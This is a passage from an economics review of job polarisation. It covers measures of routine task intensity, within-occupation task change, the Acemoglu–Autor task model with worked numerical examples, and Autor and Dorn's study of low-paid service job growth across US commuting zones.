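*Routinization, Within-Occupation Task Changes and Long-Run Employment Dynamics* (Consoli, Marin and colleagues, 2022) defines the index differently, dividing routine scores by abstract scores and leaving out non-routine manual work. If we do the same with the invented scores, the clerk stays at 1.39 and the manager at −0.98, but the cleaner rises from −0.92 to 0.69, which makes cleaning look fairly routine. Service occupations also look routine in the paper's real data, averaging 0.35 in 1980, compared with only 0.19 for clerical occupations. Anyone using this index to predict which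 jobs computers would replace would therefore expect service jobs to go before clerical ones.

In American data, occupations with high routine task intensity (RTI) are most common around the 30th percentile of wages, not the 50th. The "middle" in job polarisation is therefore the lower middle, and routine employment can fall without reducing the number of jobs that pay the median wage.

### Asking analysts, workers and employers

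In 1998 the Labor Department replaced the Dictionary with the Occupational Information Network, or O*NET, which is more up to date but harder to use. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets*, Autor (2013) counted 400 rating scales in the 2009 release, for about 1,000 occupations, and complained that many were vague or repetitive. On the scale for "systems evaluation", finding out why a colleague missed a deadline is level 2, understanding why a client dislikes a product is level 4, and evaluating a computer system's performance is level 6. Judging a computer doesn't obviously require more of this ability than judging a client's complaint. With so many scales, researchers can easily find some that give the answer they expected.

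Both databases assign the same tasks to everyone in an occupation, but surveys of individual workers show large differences within occupations. In *The Task Content of Occupations*, Bittarello, Kramarz and Maitre (2018) grouped French bank clerks by the exact combination of tasks they reported, and no group contained more than 13 per cent of the clerks. Across all French workers, occupation, education, region and personal characteristics together explained at most a quarter of the variation in reported tasks.

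Workers and economists mean different things by "routine". Autor and the sociologist Michael Handel asked a sample of Americans how much of their day they spent on short, repetitive tasks. Cleaners, guards and food-service workers reported about as much as clerks did, and transport workers reported considerably more. They were right in the ordinary sense of the word. Mopping floors is monotonous, but it is hard to automate because a machine has to recognise wet patches and steer around chairs. Autor later called the question naive and suggested asking workers which concrete tasks they do, then having experts decide which of those a machine could perform.

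In a 2014 study of Germany described by Sebastian and Biagi, Matthes and colleagues asked workers whether they had to learn new things, solve difficult problems or react to the unexpected, and counted work as routine if it involved little of this. These questions are easier to answer, but they still don't measure what a computer can do, which changes from year to year even if the worker's tasks don't.

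Researchers sometimes define routine work in a way that assumes the result they are testing for. Sebastian and Biagi note that Autor and Handel counted a lack of face-to-face contact with customers as one sign of routine work. Jobs without such contact are often middle-paid office and factory jobs, whether or not anyone could program them. Under this definition, a decline in routine work will almost automatically look like a decline in middle-paid jobs. Sebastian and Biagi also question using quality control as an indicator, because checking parts on a production line may be repetitive while quality control elsewhere is not. They say the choice of variables in this literature is often completely arbitrary.

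Job advertisements, a newer source, show what employers ask for at a particular moment, and researchers can compare advertisements for the same occupation across firms and years. Consoli and colleagues note that advertisements don't represent all jobs equally well and are least reliable for low-skilled work. This seriously limits their use in studying the lower half of the wage ranking.

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
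|---|---|---|
| Dictionary of Occupational Titles | Examiners observed workplaces; editions go back to 1939 | Rare updates; one score per occupation |
| O*NET | More recent, with far more detail | Hundreds of vague scales; one score per occupation |
| Worker surveys | Differences between people in the same job | Workers understand "routine" as repetitive |
| Job advertisements | Frequent, and specific to each employer | Poor coverage of low-skilled work |

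### How occupations changed from the inside

Germany has one of the longest records of what individual workers do, from a survey that began in 1979. Spitz-Oener used it in a 2006 study to follow detailed occupations up to 1999. According to Autor, this line of research found that most of the change in German work happened within occupations rather than through people moving between them. If so, studies that hold each occupation's tasks fixed miss most of the change. But the survey's questions varied between waves, so the size of the change is uncertain.

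Consoli and colleagues built a series for 322 US occupations from 1980 to 2010 by matching scales in the Dictionary to similar ones in O*NET. They split the fall in their routine index into three parts.

| Source of the change in the index | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s | 1980–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes inside occupations | +0.022 | −0.072 | −0.011 | −0.062 |
| Movement between occupations | −0.032 | −0.025 | −0.011 | −0.067 |
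| Movement between industries | −0.018 | −0.010 | −0.009 | −0.037 |
| **Total** | **−0.028** | **−0.107** | **−0.031** | **−0.166** |

Changes inside occupations make up 37 per cent of the fall over thirty years and 67 per cent of the fall in the 1990s. However, the scores for 1990 come from the Dictionary and those for 2000 from O*NET, so the largest change occurs where the source changes. Consoli and colleagues compared the two sets of scores and found a significant break in the average for only one of their four scales, the clerical one, but they still warn that the match may bias their results. In their data, professional and managerial jobs become much less routine in the 1990s and then swing most of the way back in the 2000s, which looks more like a fault in the measure than a change in the jobs.

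Consoli and colleagues found that occupations became slightly more routine in the 1980s, whereas Autor and colleagues had found that routine cognitive work declined within occupations during that decade. Both teams used the 1977 and 1991 editions of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, but they chose different scales and weighted the detailed job titles differently, which was enough to change the direction of the result.

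A study of newspaper job advertisements by Atalay and colleagues (2020) offers some independent support for the finding about the 1990s. According to Consoli and colleagues, it also found that change within American occupations was faster in that decade than in the 1980s. Consoli and colleagues think the advertisements capture changes in professional work better than their own index does, but changes in clerical and blue-collar work less well.

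They also found that, among occupations that were equally routine at the start, employment and wages grew faster in those that moved furthest away from routine tasks. The change in tasks may have protected workers, or occupations that were growing for other reasons may have had more room to change.

French workers reported the opposite trend. Between 1991 and 2013, the share who said they made repetitive movements rose from 30 to 41 per cent, and the share whose pace of work depended on machinery rose from 13 to 18 per cent. Bittarello and colleagues attribute this to the supply of graduates, which grew from 18 to 36 per cent of the workforce while their pay advantage shrank. A bank that keeps scarce, expensive graduates on work that needs them will also give them some of the form-filling once they are plentiful and cheaper. Among bank clerks, the share of graduates rose from 14 to 58 per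 cent, and the job came to involve more routine tasks and fewer decisions.

To test this explanation, Bittarello and colleagues compared 483 combinations of region and occupation. Graduates might move to places where employers are already changing what jobs involve, so the researchers used only the part of the increase in the graduate share that was predictable from earlier surveys, mainly because older, less educated workers were reaching retirement age. A rise of 10 percentage points in the graduate share had two small effects. It made work within an occupation more routine, by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. It also shifted employment towards less routine occupations, so the average job in the region became less routine, by about 14 per cent of a standard deviation.

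The French results contradict the American ones less directly than they seem to, because the French study measures a loss of autonomy, which can happen whether or not the work is easy to program. In the French survey, "routine" means repetition, daily production targets and a pace set by machines, and "cognitive" means the freedom to choose one's methods, depart from instructions and handle incidents. A call-centre worker with a strict script and a daily quota would count as doing routine work, even if no computer could handle the callers. The study still shows that the tasks in an occupation depend on who is available to do them and at what wage, as well as on technology.

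### What the scores cannot settle

Autor warned in 2013 of two pitfalls in this research, one of which was loose and inconsistent definitions. He wrote that there were almost as many ways of classifying tasks as there were papers, so nobody could tell whether two studies had conflicting findings or had only measured tasks differently. His main example was offshoring. Researchers often classed a job as easy to offshore because it was routine, or hard to offshore because it needed judgement. But interpreting X-rays takes a great deal of judgement, and doctors abroad can do it. A job is hard to move when the worker needs to be near customers or colleagues. Researchers who put routine work and offshorable work on the same scale cannot tell which of the two caused a job to disappear. Autor urged them to use separate scales and to report results with a shared set of measures alongside their own.

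Inconsistent measures are a particular problem for wages. Comparing the wages of people who do more and less of a task is an unreliable way to estimate what it pays, because people change tasks when pay changes. Suppose an insurer replaces most of its $20-an-hour claims clerks with software and gives the remaining difficult claims to graduates on $30 an hour. Average pay for handling claims has risen, but the former clerks may now earn $15 elsewhere. A researcher who looked only at the task would conclude that claims work had become more valuable, and would miss what happened to the clerks.

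Forecasting the future of work from such scores is also risky. Autor disagreed with economists and policymakers who inferred from polarisation that rich countries should stop training people for middle-skill jobs. One of his reasons was that a score for each task does not show whether an employer can separate the tasks. A software company can have a database diagnose faults and pay someone to read the answers politely over the phone, but customers soon find that this person knows only what is on the screen. The service is better when the same person can talk to the customer and solve the problem. Autor therefore expected many middle-skill jobs to last, including those of radiology technicians, electricians and plumbers, who combine routine technical tasks with others that need flexibility.

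## What happens when machines take the middle tasks

In the 2006 model by Autor, Katz and Kearney, a displaced clerk can become a cleaner but never a manager. Acemoglu and Autor dropped this restriction in *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (2011). In their model any worker can attempt any task, and wages adjust until each task goes to whoever can do it most cheaply.

### A line of tasks with two thresholds

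Tasks in the model lie on a line from 0, the simplest, to 1, the most complex. There are L low-skill, M medium-skill and H high-skill workers, and workers within each group are identical. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is one, so firms spend the same amount on every task.

Let α_L(i), α_M(i) and α_H(i) be the amounts of task i that one low-skill, medium-skill and high-skill worker produces, respectively. The main assumption, about comparative advantage, is that the ratios α_L(i)/α_M(i) and α_M(i)/α_H(i) both fall as i rises. A medium-skill worker might be 10 per cent faster than a low-skill worker at stacking shelves but three times as fast at bookkeeping. High-skill workers may be the best at every task, but their lead is largest in the most complex ones.

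Two thresholds then divide the line. Low-skill workers do the tasks below I_L, medium-skill workers those between I_L and I_H, and high-skill workers those above I_H. Each group spreads evenly over its tasks, so the number of low-skill workers per unit of the line is L/I_L. At a threshold, firms must be indifferent between the two neighbouring groups, because otherwise they would give the cheaper group more tasks. This gives two no-arbitrage conditions:

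α_L(I_L) × L / I_L = α_M(I_L) × M / (I_H − I_L)

α_M(I_H) × M / (I_H − I_L) = α_H(I_H) × H / (1 − I_H)

Each side is the quantity of the threshold task that a group would produce if it did the task. Firms spend the same on every task, so equal quantities mean equal prices.

Wages follow from the thresholds. If low-skill workers do a third of the tasks, a third of all spending goes to them, and each receives an equal part of it. Relative wages are therefore:

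w_M / w_L = [(I_H − I_L) / I_L] × (L / M)

w_H / w_M = [(1 − I_H) / (I_H − I_L)] × (M / H)

Productivity doesn't appear in these equations and affects relative wages only by moving the thresholds. If low-skill workers became twice as fast at mopping floors, but no faster at the tasks near I_L, the price of mopping would halve and their pay relative to other groups would stay the same. In the older two-group model, any productivity gain for one group changed relative wages unless the elasticity of substitution was one.

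### A machine for a tenth of the tasks

Suppose machines become cheap enough to do a slice of the medium-skill tasks, of width ε, but no others. Spending on that slice goes to the machines, so the medium-skill range shrinks from I_H − I_L to I_H − I_L − ε. Medium-skill workers move into their remaining tasks, and the prices of those tasks fall. Firms then give medium-skill workers some tasks that low- and high-skill workers used to do, so I_L falls and I_H rises.

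Acemoglu and Autor proved that the medium wage falls relative to both the low wage and the high wage. How far it falls depends on how easily medium-skill workers can move, as a numerical example shows. Let the three groups be equal in size, and let relative productivity be:

α_L(i) / α_M(i) = exp(b(1/3 − i))

α_M(i) / α_H(i) = exp(b(2/3 − i))

b measures how quickly comparative advantage changes along the line. With b = 3, a medium-skill worker's productivity relative to a low-skill worker's rises about 35 per cent for every tenth of the line. With b = 30, it rises twentyfold, so hardly anyone can compete for a neighbouring group's work.

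Before the machines arrive, the thresholds are at 1/3 and 2/3 for any value of b, and all three groups earn the same. (Equal starting wages are unrealistic, but they keep the arithmetic short, and only the changes matter here.) Then machines take over the tasks from 0.45 to 0.55, so ε = 0.1. The example is symmetrical, so I_H always equals 1 − I_L and one equation is enough to find both:

I_L = (0.9 − 2 × I_L) × exp(b(1/3 − I_L))

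With b = 3, the solution is I_L ≈ 0.308. Medium-skill workers now do 0.285 of the line and each of the other groups does 0.308, so the medium-skill wage is 0.285/0.308, or about 93 per cent, of the wage in the other groups. The table compares this with b = 30 and with a case in which nobody can change tasks.

| | Before | No reassignment | b = 30 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold, I_L | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.308 |
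| Medium wage relative to the others | – | −30% | −23% | −7% |
| Workers in the bottom third of tasks | 100 | 100 | 103 | 109 |
| Workers in the middle third | 100 | 100 | 93 | 82 |
| Workers in the top third | 100 | 100 | 103 | 109 |

Machines take 30 per cent of the medium-skill group's tasks in every case. Medium-skill workers bear the whole loss if they cannot move to other tasks, but if they can, they take over some tasks from low- and high-skill workers, who then bear part of the loss.

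The last three rows show that when workers move easily, employment polarises sharply and wages hardly polarise, but when workers can't move, only wages polarise. A country with a deep U in its employment chart and a flat wage chart may therefore have had as much automation as one with the opposite pattern.

When machines replace the middle tasks in Acemoglu and Autor's model, low-skill workers gain no tasks, and their range narrows from 0.333 to 0.308 of the line when b = 3. The chapter's phrase "the expansion of low skill tasks" is misleading because it sounds as if that range widens. The amount of labour in the tasks that low-skill workers used to do does grow, because all 100 of them are still there and 9 medium-skill workers have joined them. An employment chart of the old low-paid jobs would therefore show growth. The same happens at the top.

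### Cheaper output against lost tasks

The medium wage must fall relative to the others, but it can still rise in real terms because machines make the automated tasks cheaper, which raises everyone's purchasing power. With b = 3, if machines do the slice for 70 per cent of what medium-skill workers used to cost, real wages rise by about 6 per cent for the low- and high-skill groups and fall by about 1.5 per cent for the medium group. At half the old cost, the medium group's real wage rises by about 2 per cent and the others' by about 10 per cent. The medium group's real wage is unchanged when machines cost about 61 per cent as much as its members did.

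With b = 30, machines would have to cost less than a fifth as much before the medium group broke even. So the technologies that most harm the workers they replace are those only slightly cheaper than the workers, especially when the workers have no other work to move into.

Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, reached a similar result in a model with a continuous range of skills instead of three groups. In the early stages of automation, when machines do few tasks, a further fall in the price of machines raises productivity only slightly, and real wages fall for the workers closest to the automated tasks. The average wage rises at every stage, but this result assumes that firms can buy any amount of capital at a constant price and that markets are competitive. They note that wages do worse without these assumptions.

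### Who meets the displaced workers

In the symmetrical example, low and high wages rise together. In general the gap between them can widen or narrow, depending on which group the displaced workers can replace more easily. Let s_L be the rate at which low-skill workers lose ground to medium-skill workers as tasks become more complex, measured at I_L, and let s_H be the rate at which medium-skill workers lose ground to high-skill workers at I_H. The high wage rises relative to the low wage if:

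s_L × I_L < s_H × (1 − I_H)

A small s_L means that medium-skill workers are nearly as well suited to the tasks just below I_L as to their own, so many of them move into those tasks. The width of each group's task range also matters, because losing a few tasks has little effect on a group that does half of all tasks but a serious effect on one that does a tenth.

We can change the example so that a clerk could easily become a cleaner but not a manager, with b = 3 at the lower threshold and b = 30 at the upper one. After machines take the same tenth of the line, the medium wage falls by about 9 per cent relative to the low wage and by about 17 per cent relative to the high wage. The high wage therefore rises by about 9 per cent relative to the low wage. Employment grows by 12 per cent in the bottom third of tasks and by 2 per cent in the top third.

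Acemoglu and Autor thought the United States resembled this case. After 1980, many people with a high-school diploma or some college moved out of clerical and production jobs and into service occupations, which suggested that they could replace low-skill workers more easily than professionals. The inference is reasonable but not secure, since growing demand for services may also have contributed to the move. The direction of movement may also differ between countries. Acemoglu and Loebbing cite work by Dauth and colleagues (2021) on German firms that installed industrial robots, then retrained blue-collar workers and promoted them to more demanding technical tasks.

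Economists now call these knock-on effects ripple effects, and have extended the analysis to any number of groups. In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) record them in a "propagation matrix", a table showing how much a fall in demand for one group's work lowers each other group's wage. The entries are large where two groups compete for many of the same tasks. Estimates that include only the workers whose tasks machines took over therefore miss the wage losses that spread to other groups.

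### Offshoring has the same effect

The equations for relative wages contain only ε, the width of the slice of tasks that domestic workers no longer do, so they are the same whether a machine or a foreign worker takes over those tasks. Suppose an American insurer sends its claims forms to an office in Manila instead of buying software to process them. If the forms make up the same slice of tasks, the thresholds move to the same places and relative wages change by the same percentages. If the office also charges what the software would have cost, real wages are the same too.

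Acemoglu and Autor regarded this equivalence as a strength of the model. Economic models usually treat labour supply, technology and trade separately, whereas this one treats them all as competing sources of tasks and assigns each task to the cheapest. The equivalence also makes past wage changes harder to explain. A fall in the medium wage relative to the other two is evidence that something took over middle tasks, but wage data alone cannot show whether it was software or an office abroad. Researchers need separate evidence, such as which firms bought computers or which tasks could be done remotely.

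The same wage pattern can arise even when domestic workers keep all the tasks. Suppose a new technology makes high-skill workers 20 per cent more productive at everything in the example with b = 3. They take over some of the more complex medium-skill tasks, and medium-skill workers take over some low-skill ones. Wages polarise unevenly, with the high wage rising by about 12 per cent relative to the medium wage and the medium wage falling by about 2 per cent relative to the low wage.

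Acemoglu and Autor showed that such a change can lower the real wages of medium-skill workers. This happens most readily when high-skill workers can easily replace medium-skill workers, but medium-skill workers can't move into low-skill tasks. In the two-group model, the same change raises every wage.

### Machines at the bottom or the top

Wages polarise in these examples because the machines took tasks from the middle. The next table gives results for slices at different positions, with the width still 0.1 and b still 3.

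| Tasks that machines take | Medium wage relative to low | High wage relative to medium | High wage relative to low |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simplest tenth | +13% | +4% | +17% |
| The middle tenth | −7% | +8% | 0% |
| The most complex tenth | −4% | −11% | −15% |

When machines take the simplest tasks, the wage premium for each higher level of skill rises, as in skill-biased technological change; when they take the most complex tasks, it falls. In both cases, medium-skill workers' wages fall relative to those of the group furthest from the machines, because displaced workers move into medium-skill tasks. In general, the closer workers are to the automated tasks, the more automation hurts them relative to others.

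In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) model two groups of workers in an economy where machines can do some simple tasks and some complex ones, while people still do the tasks between them. They prove that automating more of the simple tasks widens the wage gap between the groups and that automating more of the complex ones narrows it. If the two groups are almost equally suited to the tasks they compete for, the gap hardly changes, because the directly affected group passes nearly all of its loss on to the other.

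A narrower wage gap doesn't necessarily help low-skill workers. In the same model, displaced high-skill workers can take over simpler tasks and push low-skill wages down. If capital is scarce and therefore expensive, the productivity gain is too small to offset this, and automating complex tasks lowers the real wages of both groups. In the long run, once investment has brought the price of capital back down, automation can't lower both groups' wages, but the group that lost its tasks may still be worse off.

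Acemoglu and Restrepo compare these ripple effects with the findings of Beaudry, Green and Sand (2016) that American demand for cognitive skills fell after 2000 and educated workers moved into less skilled jobs. The movement of workers fits the model, but machines doing complex tasks may not have caused the fall in demand.

### Why the middle came first

Acemoglu and Autor relied on the earlier argument about routine work to explain why machines would take the middle tasks. Acemoglu and Loebbing remark that wage polarisation follows directly in the 2011 model because it has three groups and the middle one is automated. In their own model, firms choose which tasks to automate.

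They suggest a second reason to start in the middle, which is that the people at the bottom are cheap. Machines leave the simplest task alone if:

wage of the least skilled worker / that worker's output < price of a machine / the machine's output

Suppose a cleaner earns $12 an hour and cleans four rooms in that time, so each room costs $3. A robot that cleans a room for $4 won't sell. A bookkeeper who earns $24 an hour and processes twelve invoices in that time costs $2 an invoice, so software that does it for 50 cents sells well. The robot doesn't sell partly because cleaning is hard to automate, and a better robot could clean a room for $2. But a minimum wage of $18 would also make the existing robot cheaper than the cleaner, because cleaning a room by hand would then cost $4.50.

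In this model, automation begins with the middle tasks if the least skilled workers perform best relative to machines at the simplest tasks near the bottom, and the most skilled workers perform best relative to machines at the most complex tasks near the top. As machines get cheaper, they take over both simpler and more complex tasks, and employment and wages polarise. If, even relative to the least skilled workers, machines are better at the simplest tasks than at the most complex ones, they eventually take over all the tasks at the bottom and polarisation stops. Further automation then pushes all workers towards more complex tasks and widens wage gaps across the whole range, with the lowest-paid doing worst.

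To see how close the United States might be to that point, Acemoglu and Loebbing fitted the model to the American wage distribution of 1980 and to estimates of how automation had changed it by 2016. The price of equipment and software fell by 79 per cent between those years. In a simulation, another fall of 79 per cent still polarises wages, but machines take over tasks nearer the bottom, and inequality increases by more than it did after the first fall. The model's close fit to the past is weak support for this forecast, because they chose six of its parameters to match seven facts about wages and capital.

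Acemoglu and Loebbing cite more direct evidence that the cost of low-skill labour affects what firms automate. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018) studied the end of the Bracero Program, which had brought Mexican farmworkers to the United States. Ending it shut out about half a million workers, and farms replaced them with machinery. This supports the model's prediction that scarcer low-skill labour leads firms to automate simple tasks. However, the evidence concerns crops that farmers could mechanise, and doesn't show that higher wages for cleaners would have led to a workable cleaning robot.

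The prediction also complicates policies meant to help the lowest-paid. In another simulation, Acemoglu and Loebbing raised the minimum wage from $10.35, the average across American states in 2022, to $16.10. Wages at the bottom rose by up to 10 per cent and wages at the top fell by up to 5 per cent, but firms automated more of the simple tasks and employment fell by about 10 per cent, entirely among the least skilled. The size of that loss depends on assuming a competitive labour market, in which a binding minimum wage always reduces employment. Where employers can hold wages down, a higher minimum can raise pay with a smaller loss of employment.

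## Why low-paid service jobs grew

The models so far explain why a displaced clerk might look for work as a cleaner, but not why demand for cleaning would grow. Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization*, propose an explanation based on consumer preferences. Computers make goods cheaper, but a cheaper television is a poor substitute for a haircut or a restaurant meal. People therefore spend part of what they save on services that still need a person.

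### One group of jobs at the bottom

Service occupations involve assisting or caring for others, and include waiters, cleaners, gardeners, security guards, home health aides, child-care workers and hairdressers. They are a small part of the service sector, which also includes banks and hospitals. That sector employed 83 per cent of American non-farm workers in 2005. Autor and Dorn left out police officers and firefighters, who earn far more than the rest.

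The table shows each group's share of all hours worked, first for everyone and then for people with no more than a high-school education. The last column gives the change in the average real hourly wage of all workers between 1980 and 2005.

| Occupations | Everyone, 1980 | Everyone, 2005 | No college, 1980 | No college, 2005 | Real wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers, professionals, technicians | 31.6% | 40.9% | 14.5% | 15.0% | +36% |
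| Production and craft | 4.8% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 4.5% | −3% |
| Transport, construction, repair, mining, farming | 21.6% | 18.2% | 29.5% | 31.3% | +2% |
| Machine operators, assemblers | 9.9% | 4.6% | 14.7% | 8.5% | +6% |
| Clerical and retail sales | 22.2% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 20.9% | +20% |
| Service occupations | 9.9% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 19.8% | +17% |

The share of all hours worked in service occupations rose from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent, after three decades in which it had been flat or falling. Among workers without a college education, it rose from 12.9 to 19.8 per cent. Pay rose from about $8.20 to $9.60 an hour in 2004 dollars, but these were still the worst-paid jobs in the table.

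Autor and Dorn redrew the U-shaped charts with service occupations held at their 1980 share of employment, and much of the upturn at the low-paid end disappeared. Much of the upturn in the wage chart also disappeared when they let service wages grow only as fast as those of factory and craft workers. These calculations show that service occupations accounted for much of the growth at the low-paid end, but not what caused it.

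Earlier work found that low-paid employment shrank in the 1980s and grew only from the 1990s. Service occupations, however, grew throughout the 1980s. They made up 47 per cent of employment in the lowest-paid fifth of jobs in 1980, and the other jobs in that fifth shrank faster than service occupations grew, so the total fell.

### Cheaper goods, dearer haircuts

The idea behind the model goes back to the economist William Baumol, who argued in 1967 that uneven technical progress can push workers towards the activities that progress least. Autor and Dorn gave their economy two products. Goods, which include everything from cars to banking, need abstract labour, routine labour and computers. Services need only manual labour:

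Y_g = L_a^(1−β) × [(α_r × L_r)^μ + (α_k × K)^μ]^(β/μ)

Y_s = L_m

Y_g and Y_s are the output of goods and services. L_a, L_r and L_m are abstract, routine and manual labour, K is computer capital, and α_r and α_k are efficiency constants. Here β is the weight of routine input, not of abstract input as in the 2003 model. μ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how readily computers replace routine workers. The elasticity of substitution between them is 1/(1 − μ), so it is 2 when μ is 0.5.

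High-skill workers do abstract work. Low-skill workers choose between routine and manual work, and as in the 2006 model they are equally good at manual tasks but not at routine ones. The new element is a choice for consumers, who want both products and substitute between them with an elasticity σ. (In the two-group model of graduates and non-graduates, σ measured something else.)

Suppose that β is 0.6, μ is 0.5, and computers are already doing nearly all the routine work. Their price then falls so far that firms use a hundred times as much computer capital, while for the moment everybody stays in the same job. Wages, measured in goods, change as follows:

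- The abstract wage grows in line with K^β, or about 16-fold. That is how much the output of goods grows, and abstract labour receives a fixed share of it.
- The routine wage grows in line with K^(β−μ), or about 1.6-fold. Computers make goods production more productive but also compete with routine workers, and the two effects nearly cancel.
- The manual wage grows in line with K^(β/σ). Nobody cuts hair any faster than before, so haircuts become scarce relative to goods and their price rises. How far it rises depends on whether people will accept more goods instead.

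| σ | Abstract wage | Routine wage | Manual wage | Low-skill workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ×16 | ×1.6 | ×251 | into services |
| 1 | ×16 | ×1.6 | ×16 | into services |
| 2 | ×16 | ×1.6 | ×4 | into services |
| 10 | ×16 | ×1.6 | ×1.3 | out of services |

Workers move into services if the manual wage outgrows the routine wage, which means that β/σ must be greater than β − μ. Dividing by β gives the condition in the paper:

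1/σ > (β − μ)/β

With these numbers the right-hand side is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. At σ = 1 the left-hand side is 1, so the condition holds. At σ = 10 it is 0.1 and the condition fails, because consumers substitute goods for services so readily that demand for cleaners and waiters hardly grows. The condition stops holding at σ = 6. If computers replace routine workers more easily, with μ at 0.8, the right-hand side is negative and service jobs grow at any value of σ.

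Long-run wage polarisation also requires the manual wage to keep up with the abstract wage, which happens only if σ is no greater than 1. The ratio of managers' pay to cleaners' pay settles at a constant if σ is exactly 1, and cleaners catch up if it is lower. This result was striking because technology in the model keeps making high-skill workers more productive, and economists had usually expected such progress to widen the gap between top and bottom without limit.

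The American data fit the row for σ = 2 better than the rows above it. Between 1980 and 2005, pay rose 36 per cent for managers and professionals and 17 per cent for service workers, so pay at the bottom rose relative to most of the middle but fell relative to the top. The economy may not have reached the long run by 2005, but Autor and Dorn did not estimate σ, and their data do not establish that it is 1 or less.

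### A test in 722 places

National trends in services could have many causes, so the two economists compared local areas. Unlike goods, services such as haircuts have to be produced near the customer. If computers displace many clerks and machine operators in one city, the service jobs that absorb them therefore have to appear in or near that city. The model predicts that places that start with more routine work should adopt more computers, lose more routine jobs, gain more service jobs, see faster wage growth at both ends of the skill distribution, and attract more high-skill workers from elsewhere.

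Autor and Dorn studied commuting zones, which are clusters of counties with strong commuting ties within each cluster and weak ties between clusters. The 722 zones cover the whole US mainland, including rural areas. Autor and Dorn ranked occupations by their routine task intensity in 1980 and classified the highest-ranked occupations, which made up a third of employment, as routine. A zone's routine share is the percentage of its workers in those occupations. It was 29.4 per cent for the zone at the 20th percentile and 36.5 per cent for the zone at the 80th.

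Detroit, New York and San Francisco all had high routine shares, because both factory and clerical work count as routine. Orlando, with its hotels, and Houston, with its construction and mining, had low shares. The index ranks some occupations oddly, with butchers first, ahead of secretaries, and pharmacists above bookkeepers. Replacing it with several alternatives made little difference to the results.

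A zone's routine share in a given year can be misleading. Suppose a temporary boom in 1980 draws waiters in a factory town onto the assembly line, raising the town's routine share that year. When the boom ends, the waiters return to their restaurants. Service employment then grows in a town that had a high routine share in 1980, but computers did not cause the growth.

Autor and Dorn therefore used only the part of the routine share that they could predict from a zone's industries in 1950. If half of a zone's workers were in insurance, where 60 per cent of jobs elsewhere in the country were routine, and half were in farming, where 10 per cent were, its predicted share would be 35 per cent. A boom in 1980 cannot affect this number. Economists call such a predictor an instrument. It predicted the routine share well for 1980 and less well for 2000, as one would expect after fifty years. It cannot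 rule out every other cause, because a zone's industries in 1950 may have affected its later growth in ways other than through routine work.

### What happened in routine-heavy places

Zones with more routine work bought more computers. Where the routine share was seven percentage points higher, personal computers per employee, adjusted for industry and firm size, were higher by about one standard deviation in the 1980s and two-thirds of one in the 1990s. Routine jobs' share of employment also fell by 1.8 percentage points more per decade in the zone at the 80th percentile of routine share than in the one at the 20th. This effect was about twice as large for workers with no college education as for those with some.

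The next table shows what the same seven-point gap predicts for people without college. An asterisk marks estimates that chance could easily explain.

| Occupations | Share of hours, percentage points per decade | Hourly wage, 1980–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Service occupations | +1.3 | +2.7% |
| Transport, construction, repair, mining, farming | +1.7 | +0.2%* |
| Managers, professionals, technicians | +0.2* | +3.0% |
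| Clerical and retail sales | −1.9 | +2.4% |
| Production and craft | −0.6 | −0.5%* |
| Machine operators, assemblers | −0.7 | −2.7% |

The coefficient behind the first figure is 0.192, with a standard error of 0.035. Service employment among people without college grew by an average of 2.9 points a decade, so an extra 1.3 points is a large difference. The difference shrinks to about 1.0 points when the regression also controls for education, immigration, unemployment, manufacturing, the numbers of elderly people and working women, and the minimum wage.

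In routine-heavy zones, driving, building and repair jobs increased their share of employment even more than service jobs did, though the paper's emphasis on services obscures this. Men account for this difference, while women there moved from clerical work into services and made no gain in the other manual jobs. However, only service jobs had both a larger share of employment and clearly higher pay, as we would expect if demand for them were growing.

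The link between routine work and the growth of service jobs varies by occupation. Food service and the cleaning and upkeep of buildings account for about two-thirds of it, and it also appears among guards and hairdressers, but not among health aides. Health aides contributed a sixth of the growth in service employment among people without college, but their numbers rose about as fast in zones with little routine work as in zones with a lot. Displaced clerks and richer shoppers therefore cannot explain that rise. An ageing population that needs more care is an obvious candidate.

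If computers are the cause, service employment should not have grown faster in routine-heavy zones before computers spread. Between 1950 and 1970 it grew more slowly there, possibly because farm workers in the other zones were moving into service jobs. The relationship was weakly positive in the 1970s, then doubled in strength and became statistically significant in the 1980s. The difference between those two decades is within sampling error, so the change cannot be dated precisely.

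Migration broadly matched the model's predictions. The shares of college graduates and high-school dropouts rose in routine-heavy zones, while the shares of people with a high-school diploma or some college fell. Recent arrivals from other states were more likely than existing residents to be college graduates. They were also somewhat more likely to be dropouts, but that difference was not statistically significant.

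Such migration also limits the real value of the wage gains. In the model, graduates keep arriving until higher rents and more expensive services cancel the advantage of moving. Autor and Dorn adjusted wages for national inflation but not for local prices, so a waiter in San Francisco who earned 3 per cent more than one in Orlando may not have been able to buy more.

### Fewer clerks on higher pay

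In the table, the employment share of clerical and retail sales jobs fell more in routine-heavy zones than that of any other group, yet their wages rose by nearly as much as those of service workers. Nationally, the group's share of hours fell from 22.2 to 20.4 per cent while its pay rose by 20 per cent, faster than that of any group except managers and professionals. These results do not fit a simple fall in demand for clerks caused by computers, which should have reduced their pay as well as their share of hours.

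Autor and Dorn suggested that the average rose because the simplest jobs disappeared. In the earlier example, an insurer leaves most claims to software and pays graduates more to handle the difficult ones. The remaining clerks may also take on harder work, as secretaries did when they began to train staff and do research.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Across most occupations, wages grew faster where employment grew faster. Clerical and sales occupations were the only group in which wages grew faster where employment grew more slowly. This suggests that clerks' pay rose because of which workers and tasks remained, not because employers wanted more clerks. But nobody could test the explanation fully, because no consistent record exists of how tasks changed within these occupations.

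The anomaly somewhat weakens the theory's evidence on wages, as the two economists acknowledged. Falling pay for machine operators supports routine-biased change, but if rising pay for clerks is also compatible with it, the average wage in a routine occupation is weak evidence of demand for the work. Researchers need to follow individual workers to find out what happened to the clerks who left.

### Graduates, immigrants and work sent abroad

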